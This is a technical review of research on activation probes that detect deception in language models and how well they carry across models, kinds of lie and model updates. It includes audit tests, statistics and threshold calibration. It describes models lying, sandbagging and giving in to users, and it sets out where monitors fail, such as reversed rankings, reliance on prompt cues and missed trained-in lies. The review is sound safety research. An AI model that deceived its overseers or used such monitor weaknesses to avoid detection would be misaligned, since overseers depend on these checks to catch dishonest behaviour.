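Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, ran the most direct test so far of whether a deception detector carries across model families. Instead of fitting a map, as most of the refusal studies did, the study used relative representations, which describe an activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples called anchors. All the models read the same 48 neutral prompts. If aᵢ is a model's activation for anchor i, the code for a new activation h is

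r(h) = (cos(h, a₁), cos(h, a₂), …, cos(h, a₄₈))

Every model's code has 48 numbers, whatever the model's width, and rotating a model's whole activation space doesn't change the code because it preserves all the angles. A probe trained on one model's codes can therefore run on another's. However, the code leaves out much of the information in the activation h. Any part of h at right angles to all 48 anchors affects the code only through h's length, so neutral anchors could miss a deception signal, much as a map fitted on maths problems missed refusal.

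The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once while lying in a role-play. Nyoma took activations 65 per cent of the way through each model, standardised the codes within each model and trained a logistic-regression probe. The AUC for the six transfers between families ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933.

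All those lies came from one role-play template. A second format was a bluffing game, in which the prompt asked the model to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other averaged 0.873 within a family and 0.821 across families. Most transfers between formats were statistically significant, though the paper reports the number as 16 out of 18 in one place and 17 out of 18 in another.

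The test uses only 24 facts. One false alarm in 24 honest answers is a rate of 4 per cent, so the test can't show how the probe would do at the 1 per cent that a monitor might allow. The templates are a bigger concern, because the role-play prompts set up a game of fiction while the honest prompts are short, direct questions. The bluffing game is worded differently but still includes an instruction to mislead someone, so a probe that only detects such instructions could pass both tests.

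The lie prompts were also longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90. AUCs fell sharply for transfers involving Phi-3, from 0.96 to nearly 0 in the case of Qwen to Phi-3. An AUC near 0 means the probe still separated lies from honest answers but in reverse, scoring almost every honest answer above almost every lie. Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the filler, so the cause could be prompt length or the padding itself, and the paper doesn't establish which.

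The direction also failed to control whether Qwen lied. Adding it to honest runs never produced a plausible false answer, and subtracting it from lying runs never restored the truth. Adding it did remove the correct word from the output on all eight test facts, which at first looked like success, but the output no longer made sense. These results leave open whether the direction has any role in lying.

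Nyoma also describes a signal that needs no carrying, because researchers compute it afresh in each model. If a response's hidden states have singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, their residual rank is

1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The score is high when eight directions are not enough to summarise the activations. In three chat models, every lie scored higher than the honest answer to the same question. Wrongness alone doesn't explain this, because a GPT-2 model that had learned the true answers but lied when given a trigger scored more than twice as high as one trained only on the wrong answers. But the method identifies a lie by comparing it with an honest answer to the same question, which a monitor would not have. In the smallest chat model, ordinary hallucinations also scored higher than honest answers.

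### Tests on more and larger models

No published study appears to have carried a fixed deception detector between models much larger than these. Two studies from late 2026 did carry probes for related properties. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) used angles instead of cosines and joined the activations of all layers into one long vector, which removed the need to match layers between models. On a test of general knowledge, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a native probe. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance.

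A probe carried over from another model can also miss a signal that is clearly there. Among probes that predict whether a model's maths solution will be correct, carried ones scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while those trained on that model scored about 0.79.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, compared relative representations with a rotation fitted on 600 sentences, using six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The median AUROC over four tasks, including unsafe requests and truthfulness, was 0.82 for the rotation and 0.71 for relative representations. A rotation might therefore carry a deception probe better than relative representations did in *Rift*.

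Their result on sycophancy is closer to deception, because the label depends on whether the target model changes its answer to agree with the user. A logistic probe fell from 0.82 natively to 0.62 after transfer, and a difference of averages fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Models often gave in on different prompts, and agreement between their labels was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one shared set of prompts, this disagreement accounted for nearly all of the loss for the difference of averages. The transferred probe had learned which prompts make the source model give in, and even a perfect map between the models can't show which prompts make the target give in. The test covered only 32 claims, but the same problem could easily arise with deception.

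Alpman and Altun also tested a chain of maps, which the refusal studies had not done. They fitted rotations from A to B and from B to C on separate sentences, then combined them. On five tasks, the median chain kept 96 to 100 per cent of the AUROC above chance achieved by a direct rotation from A to C. But the worst chain for recognising harmful requests kept only 47 per cent, so the team couldn't tell from the median whether its own chain was a bad one. None of the five labels depended on the target model's behaviour.

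### Changing only the kind of lie

Deception detectors also fail when the model stays the same. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared prompts that told Llama-3.1-70B to deceive with prompts that only gave it a reason to. Luikham took the labels for the first kind from the instructions and used a language-model judge to label the second. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a probe classifies correctly.

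| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98% | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93% | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89% | 0.918 |

The loss is larger when a probe trained on instructed deception is tested on spontaneous deception, which is the direction a deployed monitor would need. The 89 per cent is also the result for the best of several token positions. A probe that also had to name the type of deception did much worse, identifying only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of omissions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it generalises better. The labels may also have helped, since a probe can't match a judge's labels just by detecting an instruction.

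Steering usually had a stronger effect with the direction derived from instructed data than with the one derived from spontaneous data. On spontaneous prompts, the instructed direction raised the fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. Deception directions can therefore change behaviour in a large model, and the failure in *Rift* may be specific to its small model or its method.

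In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B using one collection of lies and tested them on four others. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic probe at two depths. The last column gives a ceiling from a probe that was trained on half of each test set and uses the model's state after a follow-up question.

| Kind of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Ceiling at 66% |
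|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

No single depth works for all four, so a layer chosen for one kind of lie could reverse the ranking for another. Mixing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations in the training data didn't help, and the mixture was never the best choice. Sparse autoencoder features didn't help either. In Gemma-2-27B, probes on these features scored about the same as probes on raw activations, or slightly lower, so matching features instead of carrying a probe is unlikely to remove the problem.

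Moustafa and colleagues take the 0.13 as a sign that the model represents a denial of hazardous knowledge as the inverse of a direct fabrication. Layer depth and wording may explain much of this result. In Llama-3.3-70B, Al Zami and colleagues found that a standard probe scored 0.109 on the same kind of lie at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Even the higher score means little, because the top few per cent of random directions reached about 0.926, and the probe caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

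Sometimes the signal is present but ordinary training doesn't isolate it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play lies in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They then used labelled examples of the new lies to select 8 to 15 of the 100 main directions of variation in the role-play data, and retrained the probe in those directions on role-play alone. The scores rose to about 0.93 and 0.83. When a language model instead selected the directions from descriptions, without examples of the new lies, it recovered 78 per cent of this gain for insider trading and 25 per cent for sandbagging. The team could try this in model A before carrying the probe to another model.

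Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the form of the training prompts explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in probe performance. They recommend separate probes for separate kinds of deception, which would give the team several detectors to carry to another model instead of one.

Lies that come from training are even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something and kept only responses whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Even with a new detector for each model, the median balanced accuracy of a standard activation probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. For a probe that reads the model's reply to the follow-up question "did you lie?", it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. They also tested one secret, the user's gender, by putting it in a prompt instead of training it in. The standard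 probe still did badly, so this kind of lie was enough to make it fail even without training. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its drop.

### Changing the model and the lie together

A team that moves a deception detector from model A's role-play lies to model B's spontaneous lies changes both the model and the type of lie. Testing each change separately isn't enough to establish that the detector works when both change, as a hypothetical example shows.

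Suppose A's detector learned two cues from role-play lies. One is the template, in which the prompt asks the model to play a character. The other is a habit of A's, which is to justify its answers at length whenever it lies. Each cue raises the average score of lies by 2 standard deviations. B responds to the template as A does but doesn't have the habit. Under the normal model used earlier for chains, the AUCs are:

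| | Role-play lies | Spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.998 (template and habit) | 0.921 (habit only) |
| Model B | 0.921 (template only) | 0.500 (neither) |

The detector passes three of the four tests, and each change alone lowers its score by less than 0.08. Adding the two losses gives a predicted score of about 0.84 for spontaneous lies in B, but the detector does no better than chance there. Recall at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would have given an earlier warning, since either change alone cuts it from 95 to 37 per cent.

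Real detectors may decline more gradually. Bakker and Louizos tested probes that detect unsafe answers. Averaged over two datasets, the AUROC was 0.91 with nothing changed, 0.85 with a new model, 0.78 with a new dataset and 0.72 with both, so the loss from changing both was about the sum of the separate losses. But the averages include a score of 0.65 for one of the two changes of dataset. The scores in *Rift* also fell gradually, but both of its formats instructed the model to mislead, so it tested only a mild change in the kind of lie.

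How much worse a detector performs on a new kind of lie can also depend on the model. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), native detectors trained on one deception dataset worked reasonably well on another in Llama models. In Qwen models, catching 90 per cent of the lies meant flagging more than 30 per cent of truthful answers. The team can't measure the drop in performance in A and assume it will be the same in B.

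It therefore needs to test all four combinations, and the new lies must not share cues with the old ones. Replacing role-play with bluffing is not enough, because the model is still instructed to mislead. A better test set would contain lies that nobody asked for, along with honest answers to similar prompts, in the same words where possible.

### Rebuilding the detector from a recipe

The team could instead reuse only the method, building a new detector in each model without labelled lies. Al Zami and colleagues tried this in four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They had each model play deceptive and honest characters, and used the difference between its average activations in the two roles as the detector's direction. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, this detector generalised across kinds of lie better than probes trained on a single dataset. In Qwen it did worse, with an average AUROC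 of 0.453 compared with 0.559 for the probes, and getting Qwen to stay in character much more often barely helped.

They built a second direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, with the same scripted denial after each. The wording of the reply can't separate the two groups, so the direction is more likely to track knowledge. They then tested it on lies and honest denials with the same wording, where it had to score above the 97.5th percentile of random directions.

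| Model | Knowledge direction | Score to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The Gemma result is based on only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials were also answers to different questions, so differences in subject matter could explain some of the separation. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught even half of the lies in any model.

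## Testing a carried detector before relying on it

Suppose the team's deception detector has reached model D by way of B and C, and someone has to accept or reject it. A single test score would be a poor basis for that decision because it wouldn't show whether a failure came from the original feature, a wrong match, a badly set threshold or a kind of lie that A never produced, and each of these needs a different repair. The six tests below are listed roughly from least to most resource-intensive, and the first four need no examples of deception by D.

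| Test | What failure looks like | Error it points to | Rough minimum sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recurrence in A | A's other dictionaries mostly lack the feature | An accident of one training run | 4 extra dictionaries |
| 2. Direct comparison of A and D | Every link looks good, but A and D disagree | A wrong match or drift along the chain | 100 independent texts of each kind |
| 3. Loops | The feature returns to A as a different one | Matches that contradict each other | Every loop of three models |
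| 4. Controls | Random or related features do as well | A match to a related concept, or a test that is too easy | 99 random features and 300 honest look-alike answers |
| 5. Labelled test in D | The detector misses D's lies | Any of the above, or a new kind of lie | 300 deceptive and 1,000 honest answers |
| 6. Native comparison | A native detector does much better | A signal that D has and the transfer lost | The answers from test 5 |

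A detector that fails the first or second test isn't worth the cost of the fifth.

### Tests that need no deception by D

The team can test recurrence as easily for a probe as for a dictionary feature. It splits A's labelled examples into two random halves, trains a probe on each and takes the cosine between the two probes' directions. When Alpman and Altun did this with 54 to 150 examples per half, probes computed as differences of averages had typical cosines of 0.78 to 0.97, depending on the task. Probes that adjusted more for variation within each class had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.18. A probe of that kind can score well in A even though another sample would give a very different direction.

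For the direct comparison, the team runs its saved texts through D and correlates D's scores with the ones it saved from A. It should do this separately for honest and deceptive texts, because a difference between the two groups can produce a high correlation by itself. With 30 independent texts, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from 0.45 to 0.85. With 100, the range is 0.58 to 0.79.

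If a map was used to carry the detector between models, the map's overall fit can't replace this comparison. Alpman and Altun fitted several kinds of map on 20,000 sentences. Ridge regression fitted better than a rotation with an adjusted scale, explaining 66 per cent of the variance in new sentences compared with 41 per cent. But probes carried by the rotation had a higher average AUROC, at 0.89 compared with 0.87 for those carried by ridge regression.

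For the loop test, the team matches D's feature directly back to A. If it matches A's role-play feature, at least one match is wrong, but a pass is only weak evidence that the matches are right.

For the random controls, the team picks 99 features from D's dictionary that are active about as often as the candidate, and scores all 100 on A's labelled transcripts. A candidate with no relation to deception would come first only 1 per cent of the time. The team must use different transcripts from those it used for matching, or the candidate could come first simply because the team selected it on the same data. If many random features separate the two groups well, the transcripts probably differ in some obvious way, such as length. The team should also build a direction from shuffled labels, because in one of the models that Bonás and colleagues tested, such a direction had a larger effect than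 the carried one.

For near-miss controls, which are more demanding, the team uses features for fiction, role-play and reports of fraud, along with honest answers that resemble deceptive ones. Alpman and Altun ran a similar test on detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. They wrote 100 harmless prompts containing words typical of such attacks. A classifier based on word counts flagged 22 of them, one based on a small language model flagged 43, and the carried probes flagged none.

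For deception, the team could collect 300 honest answers in which D plays a character, discusses fraud or responds to a very long prompt. Long prompts are included because padding the honest prompts almost completely reversed one of Nyoma's transfers. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent should flag about three of the 300 answers. If it flags 30, it is partly detecting something other than deception.

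### How many labelled lies the team needs

If a detector misses a share m of lies, the chance that it misses none of n independent lies is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95 per cent confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The table gives this limit, and the corresponding one if the detector misses a single lie.

| Independent lies tested | Limit with no misses | Limit with one miss |
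|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

So a detector that catches all 30 lies in a test could still miss almost one lie in ten in general. Real monitors with a strict threshold will miss some lies, and then testing on 30 gives an even less precise estimate. If the detector catches 21 of the 30, its true recall could be anywhere from 51 to 85 per cent. If it catches 210 of 300, the range narrows to roughly 65 to 75 per cent.

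These figures assume independent cases, and transcripts from one scenario often succeed or fail together. If each scenario supplies k cases and the correlation between outcomes within a scenario is c, then n cases are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1)c)

If a test uses ten cases from each of 30 scenarios, and cases from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 cases provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. A detector that caught all 300 could still have a miss rate as high as about 5 per cent.

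Few published tests have this many positive cases. Bonás and colleagues chose which layer of Qwen3.5-9B to probe using 2,560 responses, of which only two were unsafe, both from the same family of related scenarios. The probe's balanced accuracy at that layer was 97 per cent, but the researchers warn that this result is unreliable. When they resampled whole families to measure the uncertainty, 35 per cent of the samples contained no unsafe responses.

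Bakker and Louizos had a similar problem with newer models, which gave unsafe answers to only 1.0 to 4.8 per cent of the prompts in one dataset. At those rates, a test set of 200 prompts would contain about two to ten positive cases. For GPT-OSS-20B, the carried probe's AUROC was 0.575 with a standard error of 0.126, so the probe might be anywhere from useless to fairly good.

Strategic deception is even harder to test for, because few cases can be labelled with confidence. Smith and colleagues recommend changing what the model believes about its audience and checking whether its behaviour changes too, for example whether it stops trying to deceive an audience it believes is sceptical. They also warn against mixing planned deception with learned reflexes in one test. A perfect detector of planned deception might not respond to reflexes at all, so a low score on reflexes wouldn't mean the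 detector had failed. The 300 cases should therefore match the kind of deception the monitor is meant to catch, including lies that nobody asked for, and the team should report results for each kind separately.

Collecting lies from ordinary use takes a lot of work. If D deceives in one answer in 1,000, the team has to judge about 300,000 random answers to find 300 lies. Reviewing only the answers that the detector flags would take much less work, but the team would not find any of the lies that the detector misses.

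Checking a sample of unflagged answers can leave the detector's recall very uncertain. Suppose that, among 100,000 answers, the detector flags 72 lies and about 1,000 honest answers. Reviewers then find no lies in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged answers. The rate of lies among all unflagged answers could still be 0.3 per cent, or nearly 300 lies, so the detector's recall could be as low as 20 per cent.

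Success on other models can't replace the labelled test either. Bakker and Louizos chose source probes by how well they transferred among models with known labels. When predicting whether a maths solution would be correct, these probes averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on held-out models from the same group but were close to chance on GPT-OSS-20B.

### Comparing the carried detector with a native one

In the last test, the team trains a native detector on some of D's labelled cases and compares it with the carried detector on the rest. If the native detector does much better, D has a usable signal that the transfer lost, as happened with the maths probes on GPT-OSS-20B. If both do badly, the more likely causes are wrong labels, an unsuitable layer or the lack of a simple signal in D.

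Only the cases where the two detectors disagree help to show which is better. Suppose the native detector catches 24 of 30 lies and the carried one catches 21, with five lies caught only by the native detector and two only by the carried one. If the detectors were equally good and disagreed on seven lies, a split at least this uneven would occur 45 per cent of the time. With ten times as many lies in the same proportions, the chance falls below one in 1,000.

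The comparison should use the detectors' scores rather than their directions. When Alpman and Altun carried probes for the difficulty of maths problems, the carried and native directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13, but the carried probes kept about 95 per cent of the native probes' above-chance AUROC.

### Keeping the uncertainty about the match

The team may not have enough labelled lies to settle which feature in D is the right one. Suppose two candidates remain, with match probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the team picks the first and forgets the second, every later result will look more certain than it is.

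Statisticians who analyse linked files have the same problem. Kamat and Gutman (2024), in *Analysis of Linked Files*, explain that false links can bias estimates, often by making real relationships look weaker, and that ignoring linkage errors can make the results look too precise. One remedy is multiple imputation, a standard method for missing data, with the links treated as the missing data. The analyst draws M plausible sets of links according to their probabilities, analyses each as if it were correct, and averages the M estimates. The variance of the average is

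T = U + (1 + 1/M)B

where U is the average of the variances that the separate analyses report, and B is the variance between their estimates. Farley and Gutman store the links from each draw, so researchers can run new analyses without repeating the linkage.

As an invented example, suppose the team wants to know how often D's deception feature is active in 10,000 ordinary answers. The first candidate is active in 2.0 per cent of them and the second in 0.5 per cent. Treating the first as certain gives an estimate of 2.0 per cent with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. If the team instead makes ten draws and seven select the first candidate, the combined estimate is

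0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55 per cent

In squared percentage points, U is 0.015 and B is 0.525, so T is 0.015 + 1.1 × 0.525 = 0.59. The standard error is the square root of T, 0.77 points, more than five times as large as before. Collecting more answers would barely reduce it, because almost all of the uncertainty is about the match. The team should also report the two results separately, since neither candidate gives a rate near 1.55 per cent.

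For a chain, the team should follow the whole route in each draw, picking a partner in B, then a partner in C for that B feature, and then a partner in D for that C feature. If the team drew each link separately, it could combine matches that don't connect.

The probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 also leave no room for both candidates to be wrong. Dasylva and colleagues derive the chance that a record's true partner is among the n look-alikes that a search finds. If p is the chance that the search finds a true partner and λ is the average number of false look-alikes, it simplifies to

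p / (p + (1 − p)λ/n)

When p and λ are both 0.5 and there are two candidates, the chance that one of them is right is 80 per cent. The team should then use probabilities of 0.56 and 0.24 for the candidates and 0.20 for neither. If there were only one candidate, it would still be right only 67 per cent of the time.

A few labelled lies can help a lot in choosing between two candidate features, although they can't establish a miss rate. Suppose again that one of the two must be right, and that the right feature is active on 80 per cent of D's lies and the wrong one on 10 per cent. If the first candidate is active on two of three labelled lies and the second on one, the evidence favours the first by 36 to 1, and the probability that the first is right rises from 0.7 to 0.99.

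If the team has no labelled lies, it can monitor both candidates. Suppose the right one is as good as A's detector in the earlier illustration, with an AUC of 0.98, and the wrong one is unrelated to deception. Monitoring only the first candidate, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, gives a recall of 72 per cent if it is right and 1 per cent if it is wrong, for an average of 51 per cent. Monitoring both, at 0.5 per cent each, gives a recall of about 63 per cent whichever is right and avoids a 30 per cent chance of relying on a useless monitor.

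All of this depends on the match probabilities. Kamat and Gutman warn that results can be biased if the true links depend on something that neither file records. If the team estimated the match probabilities on text with no deception in it, those probabilities measure how well the candidates match in other respects, and more draws won't correct that.

### Recalibrating the threshold

A detector may rank D's answers correctly and still fail because its scores are generally higher or lower in D than in A. The team can recalibrate it by resetting the threshold on honest answers from D, as it would for refusal. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, separates the two ways a transfer can fail. Either the threshold sits at the wrong point among the harmless scores, or the detector no longer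 ranks the cases correctly. Recalibration can fix only a misplaced threshold.

Thresholds often need adjusting even when the model stays the same. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors on curated prompts, aiming for 5 per cent false alarms. On prompts from real users, the false-alarm rate exceeded that target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Alpman and Altun set a 5 per cent threshold on harmless prompts from one dataset and tested it on a different dataset, of safe requests that look unsafe. Carried probes flagged 31 per cent of the safe requests and native probes 27 per cent, so most of the excess over 5 per cent came from the change of text.

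When they instead used 125 safe prompts from the second dataset to set the threshold, the false-alarm rate on the remaining safe prompts was typically 5 per cent. The carried probes then caught 81 per cent of the unsafe prompts, and the native ones caught 86 per cent. But 125 prompts is a small sample, and the measured false-alarm rate was above 10 per cent in about one split in 20. The 1,000 honest answers in the audit are a safer minimum, especially for a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

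Moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't repair a detector that reads the wrong feature. If that feature has nothing to do with deception, any threshold that flags 1 per cent of honest answers also flags about 1 per cent of lies. With 100 lies in 100,000 answers, the detector would catch about one lie and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A team that checked only the false-alarm rate would still accept the detector, because that rate would be exactly on target.

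Alpman and Altun carried logistic probes through relative representations built from all layers. After recalibration to about 5 per cent false alarms, the typical probe caught only 6 per cent of the unsafe prompts, barely more than chance. A good average can also hide poor detection of one kind of case. In *Beyond AUROC*, recalibration brought the false-alarm rate close to 5 per cent, but detection remained uneven across types of attack.

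The team could lower the threshold until the detector catches enough lies, but it may then raise too many false alarms to manage, as the Qwen detectors did in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*.

### Choosing between a carried and a native detector

The full audit needs so many labelled lies that the team could use some of them to build a native detector. Alpman and Altun estimated that a native probe needs at most 4 labelled examples from the target to match a carried one for unsafe requests, 19 for harmful dialogue, 21 for truthfulness and 57 for the difficulty of maths problems. These estimates are imprecise, and another run gave 13 instead of 21 for truthfulness. Deception may need more examples, since these labels describe the text and not the model's behaviour. But a team with 330 labelled lies could train on 60 and still test on 270, so the carried detector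 would save it little.

With only 30 lies, the choice is less obvious. If the team trains a native detector on half of them, 15 remain for the test, and even a perfect score would only put an upper limit of 18 per cent on the miss rate. A carried detector needs none of the 30 for training, so the team can test it on all of them, and a perfect score would lower the limit to 9.5 per cent. Cross-validation, which rotates the cases between training and testing, would recover some of the difference for the native detector.

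If the team still has A's labelled texts, it can also run them through D and train a new probe on the activations. Alpman and Altun consider this usually preferable to carrying a probe, and it takes few resources by their account. Training a new probe avoids every error from matches and maps. For deception, however, the texts show A's deceptive behaviour, and D's may differ. The new probe would therefore need the same labelled test in D as a carried one.

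Carrying is most useful when the source texts are unavailable because they have been deleted, are private or belong to another company. It can also provide a monitor in the first days after a release, before anyone has labelled D's answers. The best evidence for it comes from Kim and colleagues, whose shared probes needed no calibration on a newly connected model. But their test sets were half positive and half negative, so the result doesn't show that a threshold for rare events would carry over.

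If several source models have detectors for the same property, the team can carry them all and average them. Averaging closed 38 to 46 per cent of the typical gap between a single carried probe and a native one on three of Alpman and Altun's four main tasks. On the fourth, the gap was already negligible.

Using the carried direction as a starting point for a native probe has a weaker record. Alpman and Altun trained probes on a few target labels while penalising them for moving away from the carried direction. They counted such a probe as a success if, with 16 labels or fewer, its AUROC was at least 0.01 higher than that of both the carried probe and an ordinary native one. Only the truthfulness probe succeeded, scoring 0.834 against 0.822 for the carried probe and 0.817 for the native one. For maths difficulty, the carried probe alone did better than the penalised probe until there were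 64 labels.

A carried detector can also be used alongside a native one. If the native detector catches 60 per cent of lies, the carried one catches 40 per cent, and their misses are independent, together they catch 76 per cent. Their false alarms also add up, so each needs a stricter threshold. Training both on role-play lies would probably make them miss the same spontaneous lies, which would remove much of the benefit. Reviewers can still use the detectors' disagreements to decide which answers to label first.

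A monitor may also need retesting when the model it was built for is updated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that storing a model's weights at lower precision left most monitors intact, while light fine-tuning often made them unreliable. In many cases the signal was still there but no longer lined up with the monitor's direction. The paper recommends retesting monitors after any change to the weights, then trying to realign the activations without labels, and collecting new labels only for monitors that still fail.
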